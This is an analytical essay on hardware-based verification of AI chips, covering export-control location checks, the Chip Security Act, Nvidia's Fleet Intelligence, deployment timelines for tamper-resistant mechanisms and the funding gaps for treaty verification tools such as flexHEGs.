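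Estimates of the total are much less certain. GeoComply also cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that smuggled chips account for up to 30% of China's capacity for running AI models and up to 40% of its capacity for training them. These are upper limits, and GeoComply has a commercial interest in a high estimate. Policy changes also affect demand for smuggled chips. In January 2026, for instance, the US government began to allow some sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell.

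The checks themselves look cheap. According to Transformer, IAPS estimates that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100–500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5–12.5 million a year, or at most about 1.3% of the value of the chips that the Financial Times traced in one quarter. A demonstration with H100s used rented Google servers, so the real cost could be lower. But the estimates leave out the work of investigating slow replies and any sales that chipmakers lose.

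### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The bill would have required chips to have a tracking mechanism within 180 days of it becoming law. Critics called this unrealistic because major changes to a chip take two to three years. James Petrie, a computer security expert at the Future of Life Institute, responded that Nvidia's documents show that its processors already contain the key needed to sign replies. (The institute funds Transformer's publisher, as Transformer discloses.) IAPS thought a rollout might take as little as six months.

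In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined other industry groups in asking the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

The committee passed a looser version in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have a year instead of 180 days, and could choose among several mechanisms, including timed replies and inspections of the buyer's premises. The mechanism would have to reveal illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques already feasible when the bill became law. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text specifies "periodic" inspections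 but not surprise ones, so a smuggler could borrow chips for the day of an inspection. The DeepSeek allegation suggests this is a serious weakness.

That March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The objection is partly justified, because nobody had run such a system on millions of chips whose owners might be trying to evade it. But the timing method was not new, and others had already demonstrated it on Nvidia's hardware.

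It now seems that Nvidia did not share the doubts about feasibility. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, gave to MIT Technology Review in November. Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives answering the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster wants the bill to pass, but Nvidia's later announcement about overseas cloud companies makes his account easier to believe.

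By then, supporters were trying to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the attempt in July, along with two other measures to limit China's access to chips. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

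In November, reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted Huang led to much closer scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with China. Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to add all three measures to the package.

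As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, an advocate for AI safety legislation, put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65%. He gave that estimate on the day of Scott's endorsement, which presumably raised the odds. Even if the Chip Security Act passes, the Commerce Department might choose inventories and inspections over timed replies.

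### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia already had a tool that could do some of this, called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as free software for companies that run large numbers of GPUs. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Nvidia told customers in a May 2026 blog post that the software would show them all their GPUs around the world, warn them about faulty ones and check cryptographically that nobody had tampered with them. Companies with GPUs in many countries would want these features even if chips were never smuggled.

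On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The software lets them show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. It estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a similar condition, under which cloud companies must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

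Voltgrid News points out that in the announcement, Nvidia gave no start date, did not list the chips covered, and did not explain what would happen to a company that refused. Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of what Nvidia sells in a year. Its signed reports work only on Blackwell and the newer Rubin chips, so they don't cover the H100s that vendors were selling in Shenzhen.

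Nvidia designed the software for operators who want it to work, such as a company looking for faulty GPUs. A smuggler would have a reason to feed it false information, and could also switch it off. Switching it off would at least create a warning sign, since Nvidia knows which chips it sold to each company and could ask why 500 of them had stopped reporting. That sign is less useful if honest customers' chips often stop reporting during repairs or network failures, and Nvidia has not published how often this happens.

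### Trust and remote shutdown

Nvidia's strongest public objection concerns security. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor would give them secret access to it.

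Transformer answers that timed replies need neither of these and that the bill doesn't ask for them. The server learns roughly where the chip is and nothing about the data on it. This is correct about the technology, but a foreign customer still has some reason to suspect that location checks will lead to remote shutdown. Foster told MIT Technology Review about plans for a stricter bill in 2027, which would require an advanced GPU to have a licence to operate. The licence would have to pass a check before the chip could connect, and the US government could presumably refuse to renew it.

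Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips after the bill appeared. Buyers elsewhere might come to share their doubts and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Transformer judged in 2025 that Huawei was far behind in quality and volume, which would limit how many customers left. But this limit will weaken if Chinese chips improve, and a government planning a data centre for the next decade might already take that into account.

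Another objection, relayed by Voltgrid News, is that a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location, for example with a stolen key. Location checks therefore shouldn't be relied on alone, but they are still worth having. The smugglers in the court cases relied on false paperwork and shell companies, and many would probably struggle to extract a key from a modern GPU. States could do much more, so location checks are better suited to enforcing export controls than to enforcing a treaty.

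Honest customers also bear some of the burden. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued new rules that require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the rules are meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the rules were slowing down customers who had already passed background checks. He was still happy to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

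### A tool that can cost its maker sales

Nvidia is best placed to track its chips because it controls their software, certifies their keys and knows who bought them. GeoComply could run the servers that send messages to the chips, but it can't make them sign a reply. Yet Nvidia may lose money by building the tracking tool, even if development costs almost nothing.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a chipmaker makes $20 billion a year in profit from overseas customers and loses 1% of that business because buyers distrust tracked chips. It would lose $200 million a year, almost 15 times the $13.5 million that tracking would cost in its first year at the upper end of the IAPS estimates. The chipmaker may also lose sales to shell companies that buy chips to smuggle them. That loss would be small while chips are scarce, since other buyers would take them, but it could matter when demand is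 weak.

In the earlier worked example, a donor could have solved the problem by paying for the features that only safety users wanted. Here, the chipmaker would still be $200 million worse off even if a donor paid the whole $13.5 million.

Tracking chips voluntarily can save the chipmaker money if lawmakers threaten something worse. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of a new export ban that would cost it $5 billion, and expects voluntary tracking to halve this risk. Tracking then saves it $250 million on average, which is more than the $213.5 million it costs. Nvidia resisted endorsing the bill in 2025, when the White House was giving more weight to American chipmakers' market share. It announced its requirement for neoclouds three days before Huang had to testify to the Senate. Nvidia presented the move as an expansion of its compliance programmes, and the timing doesn't prove that Congress caused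 it. But if Foster's account is accurate, engineering problems hadn't been holding the company back.

The new export rules may also help by making tracking valuable to Nvidia's customers. Rudometkin's company would adopt Fleet Intelligence to get chips into Malaysia faster, so tracking could now increase sales, which it used to threaten. If many buyers feel the same way, Nvidia will have a commercial reason to improve the software.

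Those improvements will follow the needs of export officials, who mainly need to know which country a chip is in. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs the bill, told the December hearing that each exported chip needs a tag "so we can tell what country it goes to", as Faisal reports. A treaty inspector would need to know which building a chip is in and to track chips from every manufacturer, including Huawei. The inspected country would also have to trust the servers that send the messages, and China is unlikely to accept a network run by an American company for American auditors.

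## How fast do borrowed technologies arrive?

Less than a year after Nvidia first announced Fleet Intelligence, there were plans to use it to track exported chips. Most borrowed technologies have taken much longer to become useful for AI safety.

| Technology | Early commercial product | Early form useful for AI safety | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location reports | Fleet Intelligence, December 2025 | Nvidia's requirement for overseas neoclouds, announced November 2026 | At least 1 year; no start date yet |
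| Enclaves across several GPUs, with encrypted traffic | Blackwell chips, 2025 | Outside tests on eight GPUs, by June 2026 | About 1 year |
| Enclaves on a single GPU | H100, 2023 | Audit of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 2026 | About 3 years |
| Enclaves on main processors | Intel's SGX, 2015 | Prototype audits in Amazon's enclaves, 2025 | 10 years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptocurrency Zcash, 2016 | Not yet practical for the leading models | 10 years so far |
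| Attestation | Disk encryption on business PCs, 2006 | AI servers that customers' phones can check, 2024 | 18 years |
| Formal verification | Software for a Paris Métro line, 1998 | Cheap proofs about ordinary software, 2026 | 28 years |

The longest delays are long partly because they are counted from early starting dates. Nobody wanted to audit a language model in 1998 or 2006, so safety users weren't waiting for most of that time. The GPU rows are a better guide to future delays because AI customers were already buying the chips when those delays began.

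### Does progress follow the customers?

Spillover theory predicts that a technology will develop faster when its paying buyers demand more of it. GPU enclaves seem to fit this prediction. The first one came eight years after SGX, during a period when banks and cloud customers were the main buyers. Demand for AI then surged, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's data centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $115 billion two years later. Nvidia's enclaves went from covering one GPU to covering 72 in about three years.

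That is weak evidence, since few of those customers bought the chips for their enclaves, and a company growing this fast can afford to improve almost everything. Comparing two problems with the same enclaves is more informative. Nvidia provided the encrypted traffic between GPUs that companies selling private AI services needed, but Intel and AMD still consider physical attacks out of scope, and treaty inspectors would need protection against those.

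Few vendors publish the lists of approved measurements that auditors need for attestation, despite the demand, which is a partial counterexample to the theory that demand speeds up progress. Formal verification did speed up when AI labs became heavy users, which fits the theory. But the labs also built the AI that writes the proofs, so it is hard to separate the effect of their demand from the effect of proofs becoming much cheaper to produce.

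The theory also predicts that support can vanish when demand shifts. Intel's removal of SGX from PCs is the clearest case, and a milder version of this happens with each new generation of chips. The H100 took over Nvidia's sales in 2023, and Blackwell chips did the same in the first half of 2025. By January 2026, the B300, a Blackwell chip, earned most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 earned less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Fleet Intelligence's signed reports don't work on the H100. A safety tool that depends on one generation of chips may therefore have only about two years before the manufacturer turns its attention to the next generation.

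Older chips keep some support while customers still use them. According to the research firm Alpine Macro, newer software can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was originally (Fortune, 2025). The firm also expects demand for older chips to stay strong, because running a finished model often doesn't require the latest hardware. So Nvidia has a reason to keep making the A100 faster, but not necessarily to add features for inspectors.

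### Software in months

The wait for a borrowed safety tool depends mostly on whether the tool needs new software, a new chip design or replacements for chips already in use.

Software arrives by far the fastest. Claude and its human colleagues took a few weeks to produce their proofs about 123 open-source libraries. Firmware, the low-level code that controls a chip, may take only months. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes firmware that would stop a chip from working unless it regularly received a new licence. The paper's rough estimate is three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021, and a licence check is probably simpler because it doesn't have to detect what the chip is calculating.

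The estimate comes from outside Nvidia, which keeps the details of its chips secret. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) adds that modern chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so outsiders would need its help. An attacker with physical access to a chip can also sometimes make it accept unsigned firmware by disturbing the voltage while it checks the signature. Firmware arrives quickly because it runs on existing hardware, but that hardware's weaknesses also affect it.

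### New chips in years

The most widely repeated estimate for new hardware comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security. It says that leading companies could develop adequately secure on-chip mechanisms with 18 months to four years of technical effort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), by Samar Ansari, repeats this estimate and credits the same researchers with an estimate of about four more years for wide deployment. The total is about five and a half to eight years, which Ansari gives as "6 to 8+".

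The development estimate comes from comparing what the mechanisms need with what chips already have. Aarne and colleagues found many of the necessary features on products from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, and thought moderate effort could probably fill the gaps. The hard part was making chips that resist tampering or at least show signs of it. The estimate is an informed judgement, but it isn't based on how long similar projects took, and it assumes that the leading companies do the work. Ansari warns that the paper takes its development timelines from others and hasn't independently verified them.

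Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all the leading AI chips would take one to four years. Aarne worked on both estimates, so this one adds little independent support. Petrie and Aarne say that Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but that some sources put a major change at three years from design to rollout. In I-Connect007's *DARPA Seeks to Make Scalable On-Chip Security Pervasive*, Serge Leef, then a manager at DARPA, says that a modern chip takes six to nine months to design and twice as long if it has to be secure. A secure chip would therefore take 12–18 months to design before manufacturing starts. Leef was talking about chips in general, so 18 months looks optimistic for an AI chip that must withstand a hostile government.

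### Old chips that stay in use

Data centres still have their old chips when a better one goes on sale. Epoch AI measured how long chip designs remain useful for the largest training runs. It counted from a design's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest at the time. The median was 3.9 years for the five modern designs in the study, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The median for all designs, including older ones, was 2.7 years.

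Petrie and Aarne allow 2.7–3.9 years for replacement, apparently using these two medians as the ends of their range. Adding one to four years for development gives 3.7–7.9 years. The range would be wider if it accounted for differences between individual designs.

Rapid growth in AI computing capacity helps new safety mechanisms spread, because new chips soon outnumber old ones. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). If that continued and every new chip had a safety mechanism, chips without one would make up 30% of capacity after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, about 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity slowed to that rate, chips without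 the mechanism would still make up 16% of it after two years.

But even if the share of chips without the mechanism shrinks, their number can still be huge. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents. At 3.3-fold annual growth, it would have about 50 million a year later, so a one-year delay would add some 35 million without the mechanism. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives this growing stock of chips as a reason to avoid mechanisms that need major design changes. In the earlier treaty example, around 32 hidden GPUs could be enough to break a strict limit within a year. Four years may therefore be long enough to cover most of the chips that train leading models, but far too short to cover every chip that could be used to cheat.

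A treaty would probably have to deal with old chips rather than wait for them to wear out. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's research centre CITP, puts their useful life at one to three years, partly because of heat and electrical stress, but the continuing demand for five-year-old A100s suggests that many last longer.

One option is to attach a device to the old chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think engineers could probably design and test one such device in less than two years. A secure processor would monitor the AI chip, and a sealed enclosure would protect both from tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends building the processor from existing open-source security designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. An attacker may find it easier to disconnect an added device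 than a built-in one. Progress has also been slow. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne were aiming for large-scale deployment by 2027. A year later, Ansari wrote that nobody had built their design or tested it against physical attacks.

### Will they be ready in time?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, sharply revised its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

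Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They rely mainly on METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimates that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guesses that AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup from AI by November at less than 4%.

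This is serious evidence, but it depends heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Forecasts also change quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster's median date for automating software engineering moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in August, and the big change came in November. Chip factory schedules can't change this quickly, so it makes sense to plan for both short and long forecasts.

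The AI Futures Project has also published a scenario with a longer timeline, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it recommends but doesn't predict. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The table below assumes that work on anything unfinished starts in January 2027.

| Tool | Estimated time needed | Ready by the end of 2027? | Ready by the end of 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
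| Physical inspections and cameras | None, if inspectors can get in | Yes | Yes |
| Audits on up to eight GPUs | Hardware already on sale | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs about small security programs | Weeks to months | Yes | Yes |
| Timed location checks | About 6 months | Probably, for chips with suitable keys | Yes |
| Firmware licences | About 6 months | Possibly, with the chipmaker's help | Yes, with the chipmaker's help |
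| Monitoring devices added to old chips | Up to 2 years, plus installation | No | Probably |
| First chips with tamper-resistant mechanisms | 1.5–4 years | No | Probably |
| Those mechanisms in most leading-edge chips | 3.7–8 years | No | Only on the fastest estimates |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for leading models | No good estimate | Unlikely | Unclear |

If the November forecast is right, people who need hardware for AI safety will mostly have to use what already exists. Lifland and colleagues want a pause in AI development followed by an international agreement. That agreement would have to start with human inspectors and simple location checks. Baker and colleagues also suggest interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers, which would need relatively little preparation. These methods depend on access and on people's honesty, so they would probably miss some violations that a well-designed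 chip could reveal.

If superintelligence arrived in 2030, there might be time to add monitoring devices to old chips. If it arrived in 2040, even the eight-year estimate would leave five years to spare. But governments would have to maintain the delay from its first year, long before the best verification tools were ready.

### Can AI shorten the wait?

AI may speed up its own oversight. It is strongest at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, as Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues for software engineering. The post predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% chance of completing such tasks even when they would take a person years. For AI to succeed 90% of the time, the tasks would have to be much shorter, perhaps hours or days of human work.

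A success rate of 50% is useful when a program can reject the failures. Five independent attempts would have a 97% chance of producing at least one success, though the true figure would be lower because attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason. Repeated attempts suit work such as proofs, firmware and checking chip designs, but not questions such as whether Chinese inspectors will trust an American chip, which no program can answer.

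AI could shorten a software project much more than a hardware one, as two invented examples show. Suppose a security program takes nine months to write and prove correct and three months for people to review. If AI makes the writing and proving ten times faster, the total falls from 12 months to about four. Now suppose a new chip needs 18 months of design and checking, 18 months of manufacturing and certification, and four years to replace the old chips. Making the design and checking ten times faster cuts the total from seven years to about five years and eight months, and even instant design and checking would leave five and a half years.

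AI might eventually speed up the slow stages too. AI that beats top experts at nearly everything could help run chip factories and prepare certification documents. The AI boom also makes companies buy new chips sooner. But silicon wafers still spend months in a factory, and somebody has to install the finished chips. Rival governments would also want their own people to examine a design, particularly if AI had produced it.

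AI also helps attackers. By late 2026, discoveries disclosed by AI companies had led the NSA to warn about cryptography in current use. Engineers can often fix a software flaw within weeks or months, but fixing a flaw in a chip's circuits may require designing a new chip and retiring the old ones, which could take most of a decade on the estimates above. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. The defence would then depend on chips designed before AI was this good at finding flaws.

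Chipmakers can use the same AI to search a design for flaws before they manufacture it, when corrections cost little. This would make the next generation of chips safer but wouldn't fix the millions already installed.

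## What does the market leave unfunded?

A chip mechanism that takes four to eight years to develop and spread will be ready in time only if someone funds it early. According to spillover theory, companies will spend somewhat too little on security features that everyone wants and almost nothing on features that only safety users want.

The shortfall in shared features is hard to measure, but some evidence fits the prediction. Nvidia left out encryption between H100s, few vendors publish the measurements that attestation depends on, and chipmakers pay outsiders little to find flaws. However, Nvidia added the encryption one generation later, and banks and cloud companies have their own reasons to demand the rest. A shortfall is easier to check for in features that only safety users want.

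### Four features with few buyers

| Feature | Closest commercial demand | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to an owner with physical access | Banks' cryptographic hardware; blockchain projects; AI labs guarding their weights | Sealed devices for cryptography, but not for AI chips |
| An account of all of a chip's work | Cloud billing and debugging | Counters on current chips; designs for something stronger |
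| Designs that rival states can both inspect | Large buyers that want to check their suppliers | Open designs for small security blocks |
| Proof of how a model was trained | Customers worried about tampered models | Signed records made in enclaves; research protocols |

Companies already sell hardware that resists physical attack. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, that have the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, although researchers broke an older IBM model. AI chips are harder to seal because they produce so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. Any opening that lets air or coolant through could also let in an attacker's probe.

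Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, memory use and network traffic. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari explains that these counters were designed for debugging and that firmware can access them, so their readings are weak evidence if the chip's owner wants to cheat. Cloud companies have little reason to pay for better counters, since they can bill customers by the hour. One proposal is to scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. These would be harder to bypass, but Ansari doubts that they have room to protect their own secrets.

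Research on proving how a model was trained goes back several years. In one approach, proof-of-learning, the developer regularly saves the model's weights during training and records the data used between saves. A verifier then reruns some stretches of the training and checks that each leads from one saved version to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer divides a run into 1,000 stretches and falsifies ten. A verifier who reruns 100 at random has about a 65% chance of picking at least one false stretch, using a tenth of the original training computation. Rerunning a false stretch won't expose it if the developer has found a way to make it look right, and Ansari notes that nobody has yet proved these protocols secure.

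Some companies work on this too. Petrie and Aarne mention two, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that use enclaves to sign a record of the software and data that went into a model. A business buying a model might want such a record to check that nobody had planted a hidden flaw in it. But the record is only as reliable as the enclave, and the developer may own the machine the enclave runs on, which might let it tamper with the enclave.

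### Which treaty tools are ready?

Ansari compiled 20 hardware mechanisms from proposals published between 2022 and 2026 and rated each one's readiness. The ratings adapt a nine-level scale that engineers use for new technology:

- **Usable now** (levels 7–9): a working prototype or product exists.
- **Near-term** (levels 4–6): it needs engineering but no basic research.
- **Needs research and development** (levels 2–3): it is plausible but has no working prototype.
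- **Speculative** (level 1): it is an idea with no clear way to build it.

Ansari also judged how well each mechanism suits domestic regulation, a deal between two countries, a treaty among many, and voluntary action by companies. Six of the mechanisms form the core of a system for checking compliance with a treaty.

| Core mechanism for a treaty | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Usable now |
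| Controls on chip factories and their equipment | Partly usable now |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | Needs research and development |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches built into chips | Needs research and development |

A treaty might also require several governments to approve a large training run cryptographically before it could start, a mechanism Ansari rates as speculative. A domestic regulator can do much of its work with cloud companies' records, customer identity checks, and reporting rules, which are all usable now or nearly so. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties most need are also the least mature.

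These ratings are one researcher's judgements of the public literature, not based on an expert survey or tests. When sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Secret government or company projects may be further along. The rating for enclaves is probably too low, because it rests partly on the outdated belief that they can't cover several GPUs.

The pattern is also weaker evidence of underinvestment than it seems, because a tool that must withstand a hostile government is harder to build than a billing record and would probably lag even with generous funding. Location checks are a better test because the software is cheap. Even so, Nvidia didn't require overseas cloud companies to report their chips' locations until Congress had spent 18 months considering a law.

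### What donors have paid for

Baker and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, the main unsolved problems in checking AI agreements "mostly receive little to no work". They attribute this to the unusual situation of a treaty inspector, whom a government could deceive by making the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user all work together. Commercial buyers nearly always trust at least one of these parties. If they trust the designer, they don't need to check that a finished chip matches its blueprint, and if they trust the chip's counters, they don't need a separate power meter to estimate how hard it is working. Several security experts told Baker and colleagues that the treaty scenarios differed from the ones they usually work on.

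They found this partly because they built the list from problems that had received little work relative to their difficulty. Still, they counted only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and another $2–10 million that a funder expected to award in 2025.

The 2024 money came from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn ($2.7 million), the Future of Life Institute ($1 million) and Blake Borgeson ($0.4 million). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants of $1.34 million to Earendil for two projects, $1.23 million to Amodo Design and $461,000 to TamperSec. Most of the rest was to go to universities.

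In its 2025 *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, asked for prototypes of location checks and chip licences, sealed enclosures that would fit existing Nvidia GPUs, and teams to attack the results. Longview's later review of 2025 gives a total of over $50 million for all causes, but no separate figure for hardware.

Together the two rounds come to $6.1–14.1 million. Nvidia's data centre business brought in about $115 billion in the year to January 2025. Most of that has nothing to do with security, and Nvidia's accounts don't separate out its spending on enclaves. But if Nvidia spent a thousandth of the revenue on them, that would be $115 million in one year, at least eight times what the donors offered over two years.

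An essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes a public programme of about $30 million over three years to build a mature prototype of verification hardware. Its author, who also worked on the flexHEG reports described below, argues that companies are "unlikely to develop" such hardware "on their own" because none has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. For Nvidia, the main problem is probably incentives, since it already employs many of the engineers the programme would need and takes in $30 million of data centre revenue in under two and a half hours.

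### A guard beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most detailed design made for safety users. David Dalrymple had the original idea, and the UK agency ARIA commissioned three reports on it. The theory predicted that a donor or a government would have to pay for such a feature, and both have.

Like the monitoring devices proposed for old chips, the design pairs the AI chip with a much simpler guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through the guarantee processor, which can inspect it, encrypt it and sign statements about it. Because the guarantee processor treats the AI chip as a black box, its own design can be public while the AI chip's stays secret.

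The enclosure could contain a fine mesh of wires whose electrical properties change if somebody cuts or drills through it. If the agreement only requires inspectors to check whether a country has kept its promises, the enclosure just has to show that somebody opened it. If the agreement also requires the hardware to stop forbidden work, the hardware must disable the AI chip before the intruder can remove the guard, for example by sending a surge of voltage through the chip.

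One use would be to count the operations that went into training a model. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its answer back. If each guarantee processor kept a single total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, for a total of 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting by having each processor keep a log with a separate entry for each chip. When data arrives with a log attached, the processor compares that log with its own and keeps the higher figure for each chip. A's log then contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

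Someone could cheat by splitting a large training run into several small ones and feeding the results of each into the next disguised as ordinary data. The guarantee processor could therefore accept incoming data only if an auditor has vouched for it or someone registered its fingerprint months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month wait between runs, reaching 10²⁷ operations would take ten runs and nine waits, or at least 27 months.

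The same hardware could confirm a chip's location, run a safety test without revealing the model, or restrict a model to approved machines. Governments could agree that any change to the rules needs signatures from, for example, three of five countries. But the hardware can't determine what people intend to do with the results. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors give the example of a search for software flaws, where the chip can't detect whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them.

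Very little of this exists. Petrie and Aarne describe a prototype that monitors a chip's power use, and sealed devices from IBM and Private Machines show that parts of the enclosure can be built. The next steps would need few people. Petrie and Aarne estimate 2–10 person-years to adapt existing methods into an enclosure that shows signs of tampering, and 10–40 to design the guarantee processor. They estimate that a full outside effort would cost $10–100 million, but installing the result in large data centres would need the cooperation of chipmakers or data centre operators.

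Even a finished flexHEG might not stop a powerful state. Longview doubts that anything could prevent tampering by a government that doesn't mind being caught, and hopes instead to deter governments that want to cheat in secret. Ansari similarly argues that even a state could not physically alter thousands of chips one by one. This is more reassuring about off-switches, which an attacker would have to defeat on every chip, than about signed reports, which the TEE.fail researchers needed only one stolen key to forge. Inspectors would have to track which key belongs to which chip and notice if a key turned up in too many places.

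### Open designs for the trusted part

The guarantee processor's designers could build on existing open designs. Google and the nonprofit lowRISC launched OpenTitan, an open design for a root-of-trust chip, in 2019. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, a similar block that chipmakers can build into larger processors. Anyone can study these designs, and one company's use of them doesn't limit anyone else's, so they are close to what economists call public goods.

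In theory, companies usually supply too few public goods, but these companies have good reasons to share the cost. Google and Microsoft buy chips from several suppliers and want to check all the chips the same way. A chipmaker is unlikely to win many customers by keeping its root of trust secret, so it gives up little by using a common design. Safety users benefit because rival governments could examine the same public files.

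An open design doesn't prove that a particular chip contains it. Baker and colleagues warn that the open block might be a decoy, connected to nothing important. To check, inspectors would have to pick chips at random, strip them down layer by layer and compare scans with the published design, which destroys the chips. If 1% of a large shipment were altered, inspectors would need to examine about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding a bad one. At $30,000 per AI chip, those chips would cost $9 million, roughly as much as donors have offered the whole field. A separate guarantee processor would be far cheaper to destroy.

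Petrie and Aarne also suggest buying three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result, so that a hidden flaw in one would not be enough to produce a false result. Businesses have little reason to pay for three when they trust the maker of one.

### Could customers close the gap?

Commercial demand may produce more of these features than the theory suggests. Longview says AI labs are increasingly interested in hardware security and are hiring for it. Petrie and Aarne expect labs to pay for tamper resistance because they fear theft, so they advise donors to prioritize enclosures that show evidence of tampering. Customers' demand for privacy has already led to encryption between GPUs. Amazon is working on network cards that encrypt all traffic between its servers, and a similar card could one day serve as a guarantee processor.

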